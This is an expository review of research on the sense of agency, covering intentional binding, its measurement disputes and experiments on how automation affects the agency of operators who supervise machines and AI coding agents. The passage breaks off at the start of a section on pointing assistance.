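# Sense of agency in human-AI teams: effects on operator vigilance and accountability

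## What is the sense of agency, and why might it matter when people supervise machines?

The sense of agency is a person's experience of causing and controlling events through their own actions. Someone who flips a switch and sees the room brighten normally feels that they lit the room. People rarely notice this experience until it fails, such as when a cursor stops following the mouse. Some people lose it through brain damage. Patients with anarchic hand syndrome see one of their hands reach for nearby objects and feel that they did not move it. Most research on healthy people uses small actions, such as pressing a key to produce a tone.

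A person's sense of agency can be wrong. In *Sense of Agency*, Haggard (2026) distinguishes it from the facts of agency, meaning who actually did what. People sometimes feel that they did something they did not do, or do something without feeling that they did it. Both errors matter to anyone who works with a machine, because automation puts the machine between the person's intention and the result.

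An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. A developer might, for example, ask an AI coding agent to tidy up an old database. The agent reads the files, works out what to do and proposes commands one at a time, and the developer presses a key to approve or reject each one. One of the approved commands deletes a table that the company still needs. The developer pressed the key, but the agent came up with the command and ran it.

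The division of labour in this example is realistic. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it), and each instruction led to around ten agent actions on average. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the 97% does not prove that people had stopped reading them.

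Approving every step is no longer the norm. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans default to a mode where an automated check reviews each action in the person's place. Experienced users had already moved in that direction. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them letting the agent run and interrupting when something looked unusual. A developer who still approves each step is nonetheless a good test case, because they act deliberately before every effect.

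### Feeling and judgement

*The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) splits the sense of agency into two levels, a division Synofzik and colleagues had already drawn in 2008. The feeling of agency comes from automatically registering whether one caused an event. It requires no concepts, and something like it must exist in very simple animals, since even crickets can distinguish sensations they produce themselves from those that come from outside. The judgement of agency is a belief about who caused the event. It builds on the feeling but also draws on context, background beliefs and social norms. For example, someone who finds a broken glass in a room where they have been alone can conclude that they knocked it over, even if they had no feeling of doing so.

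The feeling of agency and the judgement of agency can differ for the developer as well. Asked who deleted the table, the developer may sincerely answer "I did, I pressed the key", although at the time the deletion felt like something that happened on the screen. Researchers therefore measure the two differently. They use ratings to measure the judgement and indirect signs to measure the feeling. One such sign is intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they were.

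Grünbaum (2015), in *The feeling of agency hypothesis*, questions whether there is a distinct feeling of agency to measure. The paper compares the usual view, that there is such a feeling, with a simpler one, that the brain controls movement largely outside consciousness and without any characteristic experience. Grünbaum argues that the experiments do not favour the usual view over the simpler one. If the simpler view is right, an indirect measure of agency could rise or fall with no change in what the person experiences. This would be a problem for any claim that overseers stop watching because they *feel* less in charge.

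### How the sense of agency arises

The best-known explanation is the comparator model, which began as an account of how the brain controls movement. When a person moves, the brain sends a command to the muscles and a copy of it to an internal model of the body, which predicts what the movement should look and feel like. The brain then compares this prediction with the actual sensations. The person takes the event to be their own doing if the two match, and attributes it to some other cause if they differ greatly.

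Much of the evidence comes from experiments that distort what people see of their own movements. *From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) reviews studies in which people moved a joystick and watched a virtual hand. When the experimenters delayed the hand's movement or changed its angle, people more readily attributed the movement to someone else. The same mechanism may be why people cannot tickle themselves. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a robotic device turned a person's left-hand movements into a touch on the right palm. The touch tickled more as the experimenters increased its delay, up to 300 milliseconds, or the rotation of its path, up to 90 degrees.

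The model has a central puzzle, though, because the comparator puts out nothing when prediction and sensation match. As Haggard points out, it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of having done something. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, separate agency over one's movements from agency over events in the environment, and argue that the comparator model grew out of experiments on movements. This raises a more practical worry for supervision, since the developer's finger moves exactly as the developer's brain predicts, but it is much less clear whether that match has anything to do with a table vanishing from a server.

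Part of the sense of agency seems to arise before the action, from how easy the action was to choose. In an experiment that Chambon and colleagues describe, people pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow, and a coloured patch then appeared. Just before the arrow, the experimenters flashed another arrow too briefly for people to see consciously. When the hidden arrow pointed the same way as the visible one, people responded faster and later reported more control over the colours, although their actual control was no greater.

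A follow-up makes it unlikely that people were merely noticing how quickly they responded. Chambon and Haggard changed the timing so that the matching arrows slowed people down, and people still reported more control after them. So ease of choosing can raise felt control by itself. The developer might therefore feel more in control after a familiar prompt that takes no thought than after one that demands careful reading.

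People also work out after the event whether they caused it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner held that the experience of agency is such an inference, and that it is strongest when a thought about the action came first, the action fits the thought, and nothing else could plausibly have caused it. The standard illustration is his "helping hands" experiment, in which participants watched themselves in a mirror while a person hidden behind them reached forward, so that this person's hands appeared where their own would be. Participants felt some agency over the other person's hands if they heard an instruction before each movement, but not if they heard it afterwards. Their own arms stayed still, so their brains had presumably issued no detailed motor command to compare with the movement they saw.

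Synofzik and colleagues reconcile these accounts by treating them as descriptions of different cues, which the brain combines according to how reliable each one is. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, borrow the mathematics from research on perception. The combined estimate is a weighted sum of what the individual cues indicate:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … , where wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²)

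Here sᵢ is the estimate from cue *i*, and σᵢ² is its variance, or how noisy it is. If a signal from the motor system has a variance of 1 and a cue from the surroundings has a variance of 4, the motor signal gets a weight of 0.8 and the outside cue 0.2. If the motor signal's variance rises to 16, the weights swap. A fuller version adds prior expectations through Bayes' rule, so the probability of "I did this", given the cues, also depends on how likely the person thought it was beforehand.

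Some evidence for this account comes from operations in which surgeons stimulated the brains of seven patients. Strong stimulation of a region in the parietal lobe made patients report movements they had not made, while strong stimulation of the dorsal premotor cortex produced visible movements they did not notice. Moore and Fletcher take this to mean that the intention to move, an internal cue, can create or remove the experience almost regardless of the movement. They concede that the evidence for weighting cues by reliability is indirect, because nobody had yet varied the reliability of two agency cues independently. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 studies of binding, supports the more general idea that several processes contribute, both motor and non-motor.

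These theories make conflicting predictions about how strong the developer's sense of agency will be, and only experiments can settle the question. Pressing the key produces a clear motor signal, but that signal concerns the key press, not the command. The agent announces each command in advance, much as the instructions did in the helping hands experiment, which should strengthen the sense of agency. But the agent is an obvious alternative cause, which should weaken it. The agent also decided which command to run. In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) argues that researchers have neglected agency over decisions, which Kong separates from agency over bodily actions and over outcomes. On Kong's account, generative AI mainly affects decisions, before any bodily action.

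### What the sense of agency is not

The sense of agency is easy to confuse with things that often accompany it, such as control and responsibility. In the helping hands experiment, participants felt agency over the waving of a stranger's hands, even though they did not control the movements and would not have to answer for them or regard them as their work.

Actual control is the power to make an outcome happen or to prevent it. If the developer were a contractor who cared little for the project and clicked through the prompts, they would still have had actual control, because rejecting the command would have saved the table. But they might not feel that they caused the deletion or that they were answerable for it, and they might never hear about it again.

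Felt responsibility is a person's sense of being answerable for an outcome. A colleague who was on holiday that day may feel it keenly ("I should have been there") without having controlled the agent or experienced deleting anything. Psychological ownership is the feeling that a piece of work or an outcome is one's own. The engineer who built the database ten years ago and has left the company may still think of it as "my database". Agency researchers also use "ownership" for the experience that a moving body part is one's own. Berberian and colleagues cite the surgeon Wilder Penfield's patients, who knew that their own arms were moving under electrical stimulation but felt that Penfield had "pulled" the movement out of them.

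Accountability means that other people require someone to explain an outcome and bear consequences for it. The manager whose name is on the release form may have to do both without having touched the agent or felt anything about the database. Haggard notes that courts can also contradict what a person feels, as when a defendant pleads not guilty but is found guilty. Whether someone *deserves* blame is a separate question that depends on more than how the action felt.

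### Levels of automation and the out-of-the-loop problem

Engineers have long described automation in degrees. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The level of automation is roughly the number of stages of a task that the machine performs: detecting a situation, deciding what to do, implementing the decision and executing it. Other schemes divide tasks slightly differently. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), for example, splits deciding into generating options and selecting one.

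*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from lowest to highest: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The developer doesn't fit the scale neatly. The agent involves an approver only in specified risky situations, while an agent that needs permission before carrying out anything it suggests belongs at the lowest level, with the user as operator. But an operator also does the planning, and the developer left the agent to work out the steps. A user who presses "approve" may therefore be heavily involved in the work or barely involved.

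As the machine takes over more stages, the person becomes an overseer, who monitors the system and can approve, correct or stop it. Overseers need vigilance, a sustained readiness to notice rare events such as the system's errors, but they often struggle to maintain it. After a period of supervising automation, people have difficulty detecting faults, understanding the system's state and taking over. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In the 1999 study, thirty people worked on a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. They recovered worse from the failures when the machine had been implementing the actions for them.

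In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work, alongside monitoring for critical events. By that definition, the developer is out of the loop even though they must approve every action and press a key every few seconds.

### The hypothesis and its three links

The usual explanations for the out-of-the-loop problem are lapses of vigilance, excessive trust in reliable machines (complacency) and a poor grasp of the current situation. Berberian and colleagues proposed in 2012 that these explanations hide the more basic question of whether the supervisor still experiences the system's actions as their own. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) develop the idea for AI in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* They suggest that automation reduces the sense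 of agency and that this loss contributes to the operator's poor performance. They reason that people attend more closely to events they feel they control, and that someone who does not feel they caused an outcome may also disengage from it morally.

The hypothesis contains three separate claims:

1. Automation weakens the overseer's sense of agency.
2. A weaker sense of agency reduces vigilance.
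3. A weaker sense of agency reduces felt responsibility.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Researchers can test the first by varying how much the machine does and measuring the sense of agency, but this doesn't measure how well people were watching. Showing that overseers of highly automated systems miss more errors wouldn't establish the second claim, because they may be bored or trust the machine too much, and either could happen without the sense of agency playing a part. People who have stopped paying attention may also feel less involved as a result, rather than the other way around. A convincing test would change people's sense of agency while keeping the machine and the task the same, much as the hidden arrows changed people's sense of control over the colours without changing their actual control.

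The feeling that "I did it" often goes with the feeling that "I must answer for it", but the colleague on holiday shows that one can occur without the other, so the third claim is not true by definition. An overseer who feels no authorship may still feel responsible because approving commands is their job, or because they know the company will call them when a table goes missing.

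## Does intentional binding measure the sense of agency?

Researchers who study automation often measure the sense of agency through intentional binding, a small distortion in perceived time. Berberian and colleagues, for instance, used it in 2012 to compare levels of automation. The measure is appealing because the distortion is harder to produce on purpose than a rating. But psychologists disagree about whether the distortion has much to do with intention, let alone with feeling in charge.

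### The 2002 experiment

Intentional binding got its name from an experiment in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002), in which nine people watched an on-screen clock with a single hand that went round every 2.56 seconds. In some blocks of trials, they pressed a key whenever they liked and then reported where the hand had been when they pressed. In others, they heard a tone and reported where the hand had been when it sounded. The experimenters then made each key press produce a tone 250 milliseconds later, and people again reported the time of either the press or the tone.

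To test what happens without an intention, the experimenters sent a magnetic pulse into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives movement. The pulse made the person's right hand twitch, and the tone came 250 ms later. They also aimed the pulse at a spot where it caused no movement, so that people heard only the stimulator's click before the tone.

| What came before the tone | Shift in perceived time of that event | Shift in perceived time of the tone | Change in the perceived interval |
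|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click only | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

Each shift is the difference between when people judged an event to occur in the paired condition and when they judged it to occur on its own. They placed the key press 6 ms too late when it happened alone and 21 ms too late when a tone followed, which gives the 15 ms in the table. People perceived a voluntary press and its tone as closer together in time, and an involuntary twitch and its tone as further apart. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific mechanism for binding intentional actions to their effects. They speculated that the opposite shift after a twitch helps people separate events that their own agency could not plausibly link.

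The twitch differed from the key press in more than intention, so the reversal is weaker evidence for intention than it looks. People chose when to press, whereas the pulse arrived at a random moment between 2.5 and 8 seconds into the trial. Also, only the key press caused the tone. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, a review that rejects binding as a stand-in for agency, argues that the reversal is what we would expect if people bind causes to effects, and is hard to explain by intention.

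A second experiment in the 2002 paper shows how much binding can vary when the intention stays the same. Twelve people caused every tone themselves by voluntarily pressing a key, and only the delay before the tone changed. In blocks where the delay was always 250 ms, people perceived the tone 97 ms early. When the same delay was randomly mixed with longer ones, they perceived the tone 32 ms early. With a 650 ms delay, they perceived it 11 ms early in the fixed blocks and late in the mixed ones. This complicates research on automation, because handing part of a task to a machine can change how long effects take and how predictable they are, as well as who is acting.

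### The Libet clock and interval estimation

The clock comes from Benjamin Libet's studies of when people become aware of intending to move, and researchers call it the Libet clock. Its main advantage is that it yields two separate measurements:

Action binding = (timing error for the action when an effect follows) − (timing error for the action alone)

Outcome binding = (timing error for the effect alone) − (timing error for the effect when the action causes it)

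A timing error is the reported time minus the true time. In the 2002 data, action binding was 21 − 6 = 15 ms and outcome binding was 15 − (−31) = 46 ms. Some researchers add the two to get a "composite" score, which here is 61 ms. *Beyond the “urge to move”*, a review of ways to measure agency, notes that this approach has caveats.

Action binding and outcome binding may not be the same kind of thing, which is a problem for adding them. Siebertz and Jansen (2025), in *Is the temporal binding effect in the Libet clock-task based in spatial working memory?*, put the typical shift at 10–20 ms for actions and 40–90 ms for outcomes. Each is fairly consistent within a person over a testing session, but studies have repeatedly found no correlation between the two across people. However, the clock task measures them in separate trials, which limits how closely researchers can relate them.

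The clock method also relies on people reporting a position on a dial, so anything that moves their attention around the dial can look like a shift in perceived time. *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions of time judgment* proposes that outcome binding occurs because people who know a sound will follow their key press start attending to the hand's position before the sound arrives, and so report an earlier position. Siebertz and Jansen describe an experiment by Schwarz and Weller (2022) that fits this idea, in which the clock hand changed colour shortly before or after the event and people had to remember the colour. The times they reported shifted towards the colour change, even though it was neither their action nor a cause of anything. Siebertz and Jansen tested a related explanation, that people mix up the two hand positions in memory, and found little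 support for it.

The other common method, interval estimation, uses no dial. In a typical version, used by Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, people pressed a key, heard a tone 150, 450 or 750 ms later, and estimated the gap as a number of milliseconds between 1 and 1,000. The delay varied so that people could not settle on one answer. The method gives one number for the whole gap, so it cannot separate action binding from outcome binding. A shorter estimate could mean that the press seemed later, the tone seemed earlier, or both.

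Interval estimation and the Libet clock do not seem to be interchangeable. Kong and colleagues point out that binding grows with longer delays in interval estimation but shrinks with them on the Libet clock. In an earlier study, Siebertz and Jansen also found evidence that the two methods rely on different processes. Therefore, if an automation experiment finds less binding using interval estimation, that result does not straightforwardly confirm the same finding from an experiment that used the clock.

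### Why a passive condition is needed

Suppose that the true interval between a key press and a tone is 500 ms. After pressing the key voluntarily, people estimate it at 430 ms on average. In a matched passive condition, a device pushes the person's finger down on the same key at an equally predictable moment, and the same tone follows. Here the average estimate is 480 ms. The binding is the difference between the two conditions:

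480 − 430 = 50 ms

Comparing 430 with the true interval and reporting 70 ms would be a mistake, because people misjudge short intervals for reasons unrelated to agency. For example, their estimates drift towards the average of recent intervals. Even the passive estimate, for presses nobody intended, is 20 ms too short.

Many studies use a different baseline, in which people sit still and estimate the gap between two tones. Suppose they estimate it at 510 ms. A researcher with only this baseline would report 510 − 430 = 80 ms of binding and might credit all of it to the sense of agency, even though 30 of those 80 ms also appear in the passive condition, when the person's finger moves without their intending it. Only the other 50 ms could come from the intention, and only if the passive and voluntary presses are otherwise the same.

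Kong and colleagues report that a systematic review and meta-analysis of binding studies by Tanaka and colleagues (2019) showed that the size of the effect depends heavily on the baseline. Two papers that both report binding may therefore have measured quite different things.

### Binding without intention

If binding comes from intending an action, it should disappear when a machine acts instead. Buehner tested this in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012). People had to press a button at the moment they expected a light to flash. In one condition, they had triggered the flash themselves with an earlier button press. In another, a machine made that earlier press, and in a third, one light signalled that another would follow. The delays before the flash were the same in all three conditions. In the first of two experiments, people expected the flash about 27 ms too early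 after their own press and 36 ms too early after the machine's, but 6 ms too late after the signal light. The difference between person and machine was not statistically significant. Buehner concluded that binding links causes to their effects, and that an intentional action is one kind of cause.

Experiments that asked people to report when something happened, rather than predict a flash, have given similar results. Siebertz and Jansen describe a Libet clock experiment by Kirsch and colleagues (2019) in which a motor sometimes moved the button together with the participant's finger. Binding was then about as strong as when participants pressed the button themselves. Buehner had also repeated the 2002 experiment with a machine-driven key press in place of the twitch. Binding was weaker than for voluntary presses, but it did not disappear or reverse.

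Suzuki and colleagues (2019) tried to remove the intention while keeping what people saw and felt the same. *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), written by a member of the team, describes three conditions. In a virtual-reality headset, people either pressed a virtual button themselves, watched a replica of their hand press it while their own hand stayed still, or saw the button go down with no hand near it. They felt the touch of the button in the replica condition too. The replica hand produced about as much binding as a real press. If binding required intention, the replica hand should have produced about as little as no hand at all.

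Kong and colleagues compared voluntary presses with both kinds of baseline. In the passive condition, an experimenter wearing a glove pushed the participant's finger down. In the external condition, participants only heard one tone and then another. A cross on the screen vanished shortly before the first event in every condition, so that people could anticipate a passive press roughly as well as a voluntary one. The outcome was a tone for 43 participants and a virtual light bulb for another 43.

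With tones, people estimated the interval at an average of 287 ms for voluntary presses, 303 ms for passive presses and 336 ms for two external tones. Without the passive condition, the study would have reported 49 ms of binding, but voluntary and passive presses differed by only 17 ms. With the light bulb, the corresponding estimates were 245, 238 and 274 ms, so the voluntary interval seemed slightly longer than the passive one.

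The team used Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another, to judge whether such differences were real. By convention, a value above 3 is substantial evidence for an effect and one below 1/3 is substantial evidence against it. The comparison of voluntary and passive presses gave a Bayes factor of 0.82 with tones, which is inconclusive, and 0.15 with the light bulb, which is evidence against intentional binding.

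The second figure is less decisive than it looks because a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. Kong and colleagues set the scale of the expected effect at 122.5 ms, the largest binding in an earlier study. They found that the evidence against binding stays substantial only if that scale is at least 57 ms. At 50 ms, the size of the effect in the worked example, the light-bulb result would also have been inconclusive. The experiments therefore make a large intentional component unlikely but do not rule out a small one.

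### The case for keeping the measure

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding – Is it just causal binding?*, ran three versions of Suzuki and colleagues' experiment, each with 26 people. In every version, people gave shorter interval estimates for their own presses than for the virtual hand's, a difference Suzuki and colleagues had not found. Wiesing and Zimmermann had suspected that people's guesses drifted towards the average interval and hid this difference, so their first version presented each interval in its own block. But the blocks did not measurably reduce the drift, and the difference remained when the second version mixed the intervals again. It also remained in the third version, which replayed recordings of each person's own hand, as Suzuki and colleagues had done. Wiesing and Zimmermann suggest that the hand tracking in the original study may have been too imprecise,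 but they could not test this.

| Mean estimate (ms) | Own press | Press without intention | No hand or finger movement | Binding (press without intention − own press) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, tone | 287 | 303 (finger pushed down) | 336 | 17 |
| Kong and colleagues, light bulb | 245 | 238 (finger pushed down) | 274 | −7 |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, first version | 271 | 335 (virtual hand) | 308 | 64 |
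| Wiesing and Zimmermann, second version | 315 | 351 (virtual hand) | 346 | 36 |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, third version | 378 | 410 (virtual hand) | 411 | 32 |

Wiesing and Zimmermann's experiments cast serious doubt on the Suzuki result, but they don't establish their conclusion that binding depends on intention rather than causation. People who watch a virtual hand lack both the intention to press and the feeling of their own hand moving. When Kong and colleagues kept that feeling and removed only the intention, the difference shrank to 17 ms in one experiment and vanished in the other. So the 32 to 64 ms difference could come partly or wholly from the feeling of moving.

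A more modest defence is that, although binding has several causes, any difference in binding between two conditions must come from the voluntary action if the conditions match in everything else, including causation. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, attribute versions of this defence to Borhani and colleagues (2017) and Scott and colleagues (2022). The reasoning is sound, but the conditions are difficult to match. Kong and colleagues matched movement and predictability more closely than most, and found at most a small difference in binding.

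*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency*, the meta-analysis of 75 studies, gives defenders of the measure better support. It covers experiments with the Libet clock. Action binding was modest, and stronger for more voluntary actions. Outcome binding was large and also depended on how voluntary the action was, but it varied with the delay, how pleasant the outcome was and whether people saw or heard it.

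But pooling studies cannot remove a flaw that many of them share. Kong and colleagues note that when earlier experiments used passive movements for comparison, participants usually could not predict when the movement would come. Some of the apparent effect of volition in the pooled data may therefore be due to predictability.

Defenders can also point to evidence from patients. Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026) note in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* that binding is typically abnormal in people whose sense of agency is disturbed, such as patients with schizophrenia who believe that something else controls their movements. This pattern would be surprising if binding were unrelated to agency, although these patients may also perceive time or causes differently in general.

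One could also accept most of the critics' findings and still keep the measure. The sense of agency is an experience of *causing* events, so a measure of perceived causation captures at least part of it. It is useful to know if an operator's binding drops because the key press no longer seems to cause the effect. But people in Buehner's experiment bound a machine's lever press to the flash about as tightly as their own, so binding cannot distinguish "I caused that" from "something caused that". That distinction is essential when an operator shares the work with a machine.

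Intention probably contributes to binding, but less than the early experiments suggested. Perceived causation, predictability and the sensations of moving appear to account for much of the rest.

### When binding and ratings come apart

If binding and ratings both reflect the sense of agency, they should usually rise and fall together. They sometimes do, but there are many exceptions. Even in the study by Suzuki and colleagues, a follow-up found that people reported more agency over their own presses than over the virtual hand's, although binding had been the same for both. Le and colleagues cite Dewey and Knoblich (2014) and Pfister and colleagues (2021) for similar mismatches, and in their own experiments a software partner lowered people's ratings of control but strengthened binding.

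Mariano and colleagues collected agency ratings and measured binding after every trial. Participants wearing virtual-reality headsets used an active or passive hand movement to switch on a virtual light bulb, which lit up 200, 400 or 600 ms later. The first 35 participants, whose avatar's hands stayed still, reported more agency over active movements than passive ones but showed no binding. Another 35, whose avatar's hands moved with their own, also reported more agency over active movements, and they showed binding only at the 200 ms delay.

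If the team had measured only binding, the first group would have seemed to have no more agency when they moved their own hands than when the movement was passive. Mariano and colleagues suggest that the light-bulb experiment by Kong and colleagues, which also used virtual reality, may have missed binding because people lacked the usual sensory information about their movements. That would not explain the weak result with tones, because people in that experiment sat at an ordinary monitor.

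Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional Binding Reflects Pair Dynamics and Sense of Agency*, had people press a button alone, with a computer or with another person, using haptic devices that physically coupled the partners' movements. The kind of partner made no overall difference to binding, although the researchers had expected one from earlier work on shared agency. Among pairs of humans, people who reported a stronger sense of agency also showed stronger binding, and this was associated with one partner leading and the other following. There was no such relationship when the partner was a computer.

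Woolford and Suzuki take this to mean that binding mainly reflects sensorimotor predictability, which is how well people can predict what they will sense as they move. Their results are a reason for particular caution in research on human–AI teams, because a link between binding and felt agency that holds when two people act together may not hold when a person acts with a machine.

Following Synofzik and colleagues, some researchers reply that binding reflects the feeling of agency and ratings reflect the judgement of agency, so the two need not agree. This may be right, but it makes the claim that binding measures agency difficult to refute, because agreement seems to validate the measure while disagreement seems to confirm that there are two levels. Only independent evidence about the feeling could settle whether binding measures it, and binding was supposed to provide that evidence. The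 problem is worse if, as Grünbaum suspects, there is no distinct feeling of agency to measure.

Ratings are not a definitive measure of the sense of agency either. People in a passive condition can usually tell that they did not make the movement, so a low rating may reflect what they know about the set-up rather than what they felt.

### How to read a change in binding

Suppose that developers show less binding when they approve a command an AI agent chose than when they choose the command themselves. On its own, this shows only that they perceived the key press and its effect as further apart in time when the agent chose. A weaker feeling of agency could explain the difference, but so could a weaker impression that the press caused the effect, a less predictable effect, or wandering attention.

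Both conditions need the same movement, the same delay and equally predictable events. Experimenters also need a matched passive condition to attribute any of the binding to intention. If binding and ratings of agency both fall under these controls, there is good reason to say that the sense of agency has weakened. A fall in binding alone supports only the conclusion that the perceived link between action and effect has weakened. Unchanged binding doesn't prove that the sense of agency is intact, since the first group in Mariano and colleagues' study reported clear differences in agency without showing any binding.

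Researchers can also learn little from binding about who made the choice. In *Forced Yet Free*, a paper on how magicians steer people's choices, Toida (2026) distinguishes the link between an action and its outcome, which binding concerns, from the link between a person and their decision. Toida cites an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues (2019) in which having a choice of action changed people's ratings of agency but not their binding, although another study did find stronger binding when people had more options. To find out whether developers feel that a command was their own decision, researchers therefore have to ask them.

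Binding is also a poor way to assess individuals. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* reports that 15 of 35 people in a pilot study, and 11 of 20 in a public dataset, showed action or outcome binding opposite to the expected direction, though both groups showed the expected effect on average. A company could not use binding to identify which of its overseers had stopped feeling in control. Most binding experiments also involve delays of about a second or less, whereas a developer may discover a missing table hours after approving the command that deleted it.

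Even when binding and ratings agree, researchers still have to test vigilance by measuring how many errors people miss and how long they take to catch the others. They also have to ask people directly how responsible they feel and record people's behavior, such as whether they check the next command more carefully after a mistake.

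## Does more automation weaken the sense of agency?

The first claim of the hypothesis is that automation weakens the overseer's sense of agency. Experiments mostly support this when the machine decides what to do and the person only approves or watches. But when a machine helps people steer a moving object, they often report more control than when they steer alone, unless the machine does nearly all of the work.

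### Supervising an autopilot

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) reports the experiment that much of the later work builds on. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. When another aircraft appeared in the flight path, the system circled it in red. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound signalled that the heading was engaged, and a "resolved" or "not resolved" message appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms later.

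The system detected the conflict in every condition. The experimenters varied who carried out the other steps:

| Condition | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages the heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Machine | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine |

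Each person did nine trials at each level of automation, three with each delay. After every trial, they estimated the time between pressing the button and seeing the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. Under full automation there was no button press, so they estimated the time from the green light. After each block of nine trials, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3.

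With each increase in automation, the interval estimates grew longer and the ratings fell. Berberian and colleagues interpreted the longer estimates as weaker binding, and therefore as a gradual loss of agency.

The first two conditions make the most useful comparison. In both, people turned the same wheel and pressed the same button, and the same delays followed. The main difference was whether they worked out the heading themselves or copied it from the display. Copying it lengthened their estimates and lowered their ratings. A simple comparator model would not predict this, because the hand movements matched the brain's predictions equally well in both conditions. Ease of choosing does not explain it either. In the hidden-arrow experiments, people felt more in control when a choice came easily, but here they felt less in control even though the machine's heading presumably made the task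 easier.

The drop at full automation is harder to interpret because people no longer pressed anything, which removed the movement, the intention and the person's causal role at once. The experiment had no matched passive condition to separate their effects.

The ratings have a different weakness, which is that people could have answered by counting how many of the steps they had done. Each person gave only one rating per level, after nine similar trials. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019), a review of research on cars, warns that people who notice that conditions differ tend to rate them differently, even if their sense of agency is the same in all of them.

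Berberian and colleagues also found an average correlation of −0.84 between interval estimates and ratings within individuals, which they took as support for using binding to measure agency. But each person's correlation is based on only four points, one per level of automation, and any two measures that change steadily across four levels will correlate strongly. For example, whether a person had to touch the scroll wheel would probably correlate with the ratings about as well.

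At the 750 ms delay, the level of automation made no significant difference to the estimates. This is odd, since 750 ms is already long for a binding experiment. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a time window that depends on the task, and that 750 ms was too short for this one. Another possible explanation is that automation stretched people's estimates roughly in proportion to the delay. A 10% stretch would add 225 ms at the longest delay but only 75 ms at the shortest, and a study with thirteen people making three estimates each could easily miss a difference that small.

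A developer who approves an AI agent's commands is in much the same position as a person in the third condition. The machine has detected the problem, selected a response and prepared it, and the person presses a button to carry it out. These results suggest that the developer would feel less agency than if they had typed the command themselves, but more than if they had let the agent run without approval.

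### Being told when to act

A larger experiment supports the main finding. Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, tested 180 people online, each in one of three conditions. Some pressed a key whenever they liked to produce a tone, others pressed it only after the computer alerted them, and the rest watched the computer trigger the tone. The tone came between 1,250 and 2,250 ms after the press, and people reproduced the interval by pressing the space bar twice.

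On average, people reproduced the interval 29 ms too short when they acted on their own initiative, 31 ms too long when they acted after an alert, and 84 ms too long when the computer acted. The alert shifted the estimates by about 60 ms, even though the alerted group still made the movement and could decide exactly when to press. Each person experienced only one level of automation, so people could not have adjusted their answers to fit an obvious contrast between levels.

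However, the shift is small compared with the variation in people's answers. The standard deviations ranged from 367 to 413 ms, so we can learn little from the experiment about how any particular person will respond to a prompt.

Zanatto and colleagues also varied mental workload by having people remember either two or eight letters during each trial. Workload made a difference only in the alerted group, where the average error rose from 2 ms with two letters to 61 ms with eight. The researchers suggest that the memory task competed with the key press for limited mental resources.

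This result also counts against an alternative explanation for the longer estimates under automation in the autopilot experiment. People with less to do may pay more attention to time, which tends to make intervals seem longer. If that were the explanation, people with eight letters to remember should have given shorter estimates than people with two, but their estimates were longer or no different.

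The same team used shorter delays, from 500 to 1,500 ms, in *Human-machine sense of agency* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021). Binding was again strongest with the least automation, and it was stronger under the lower workload. Overseers often have other work to do, so an experiment in which participants only have to press a button may overstate how much agency overseers feel on the job.

### Help with pointing

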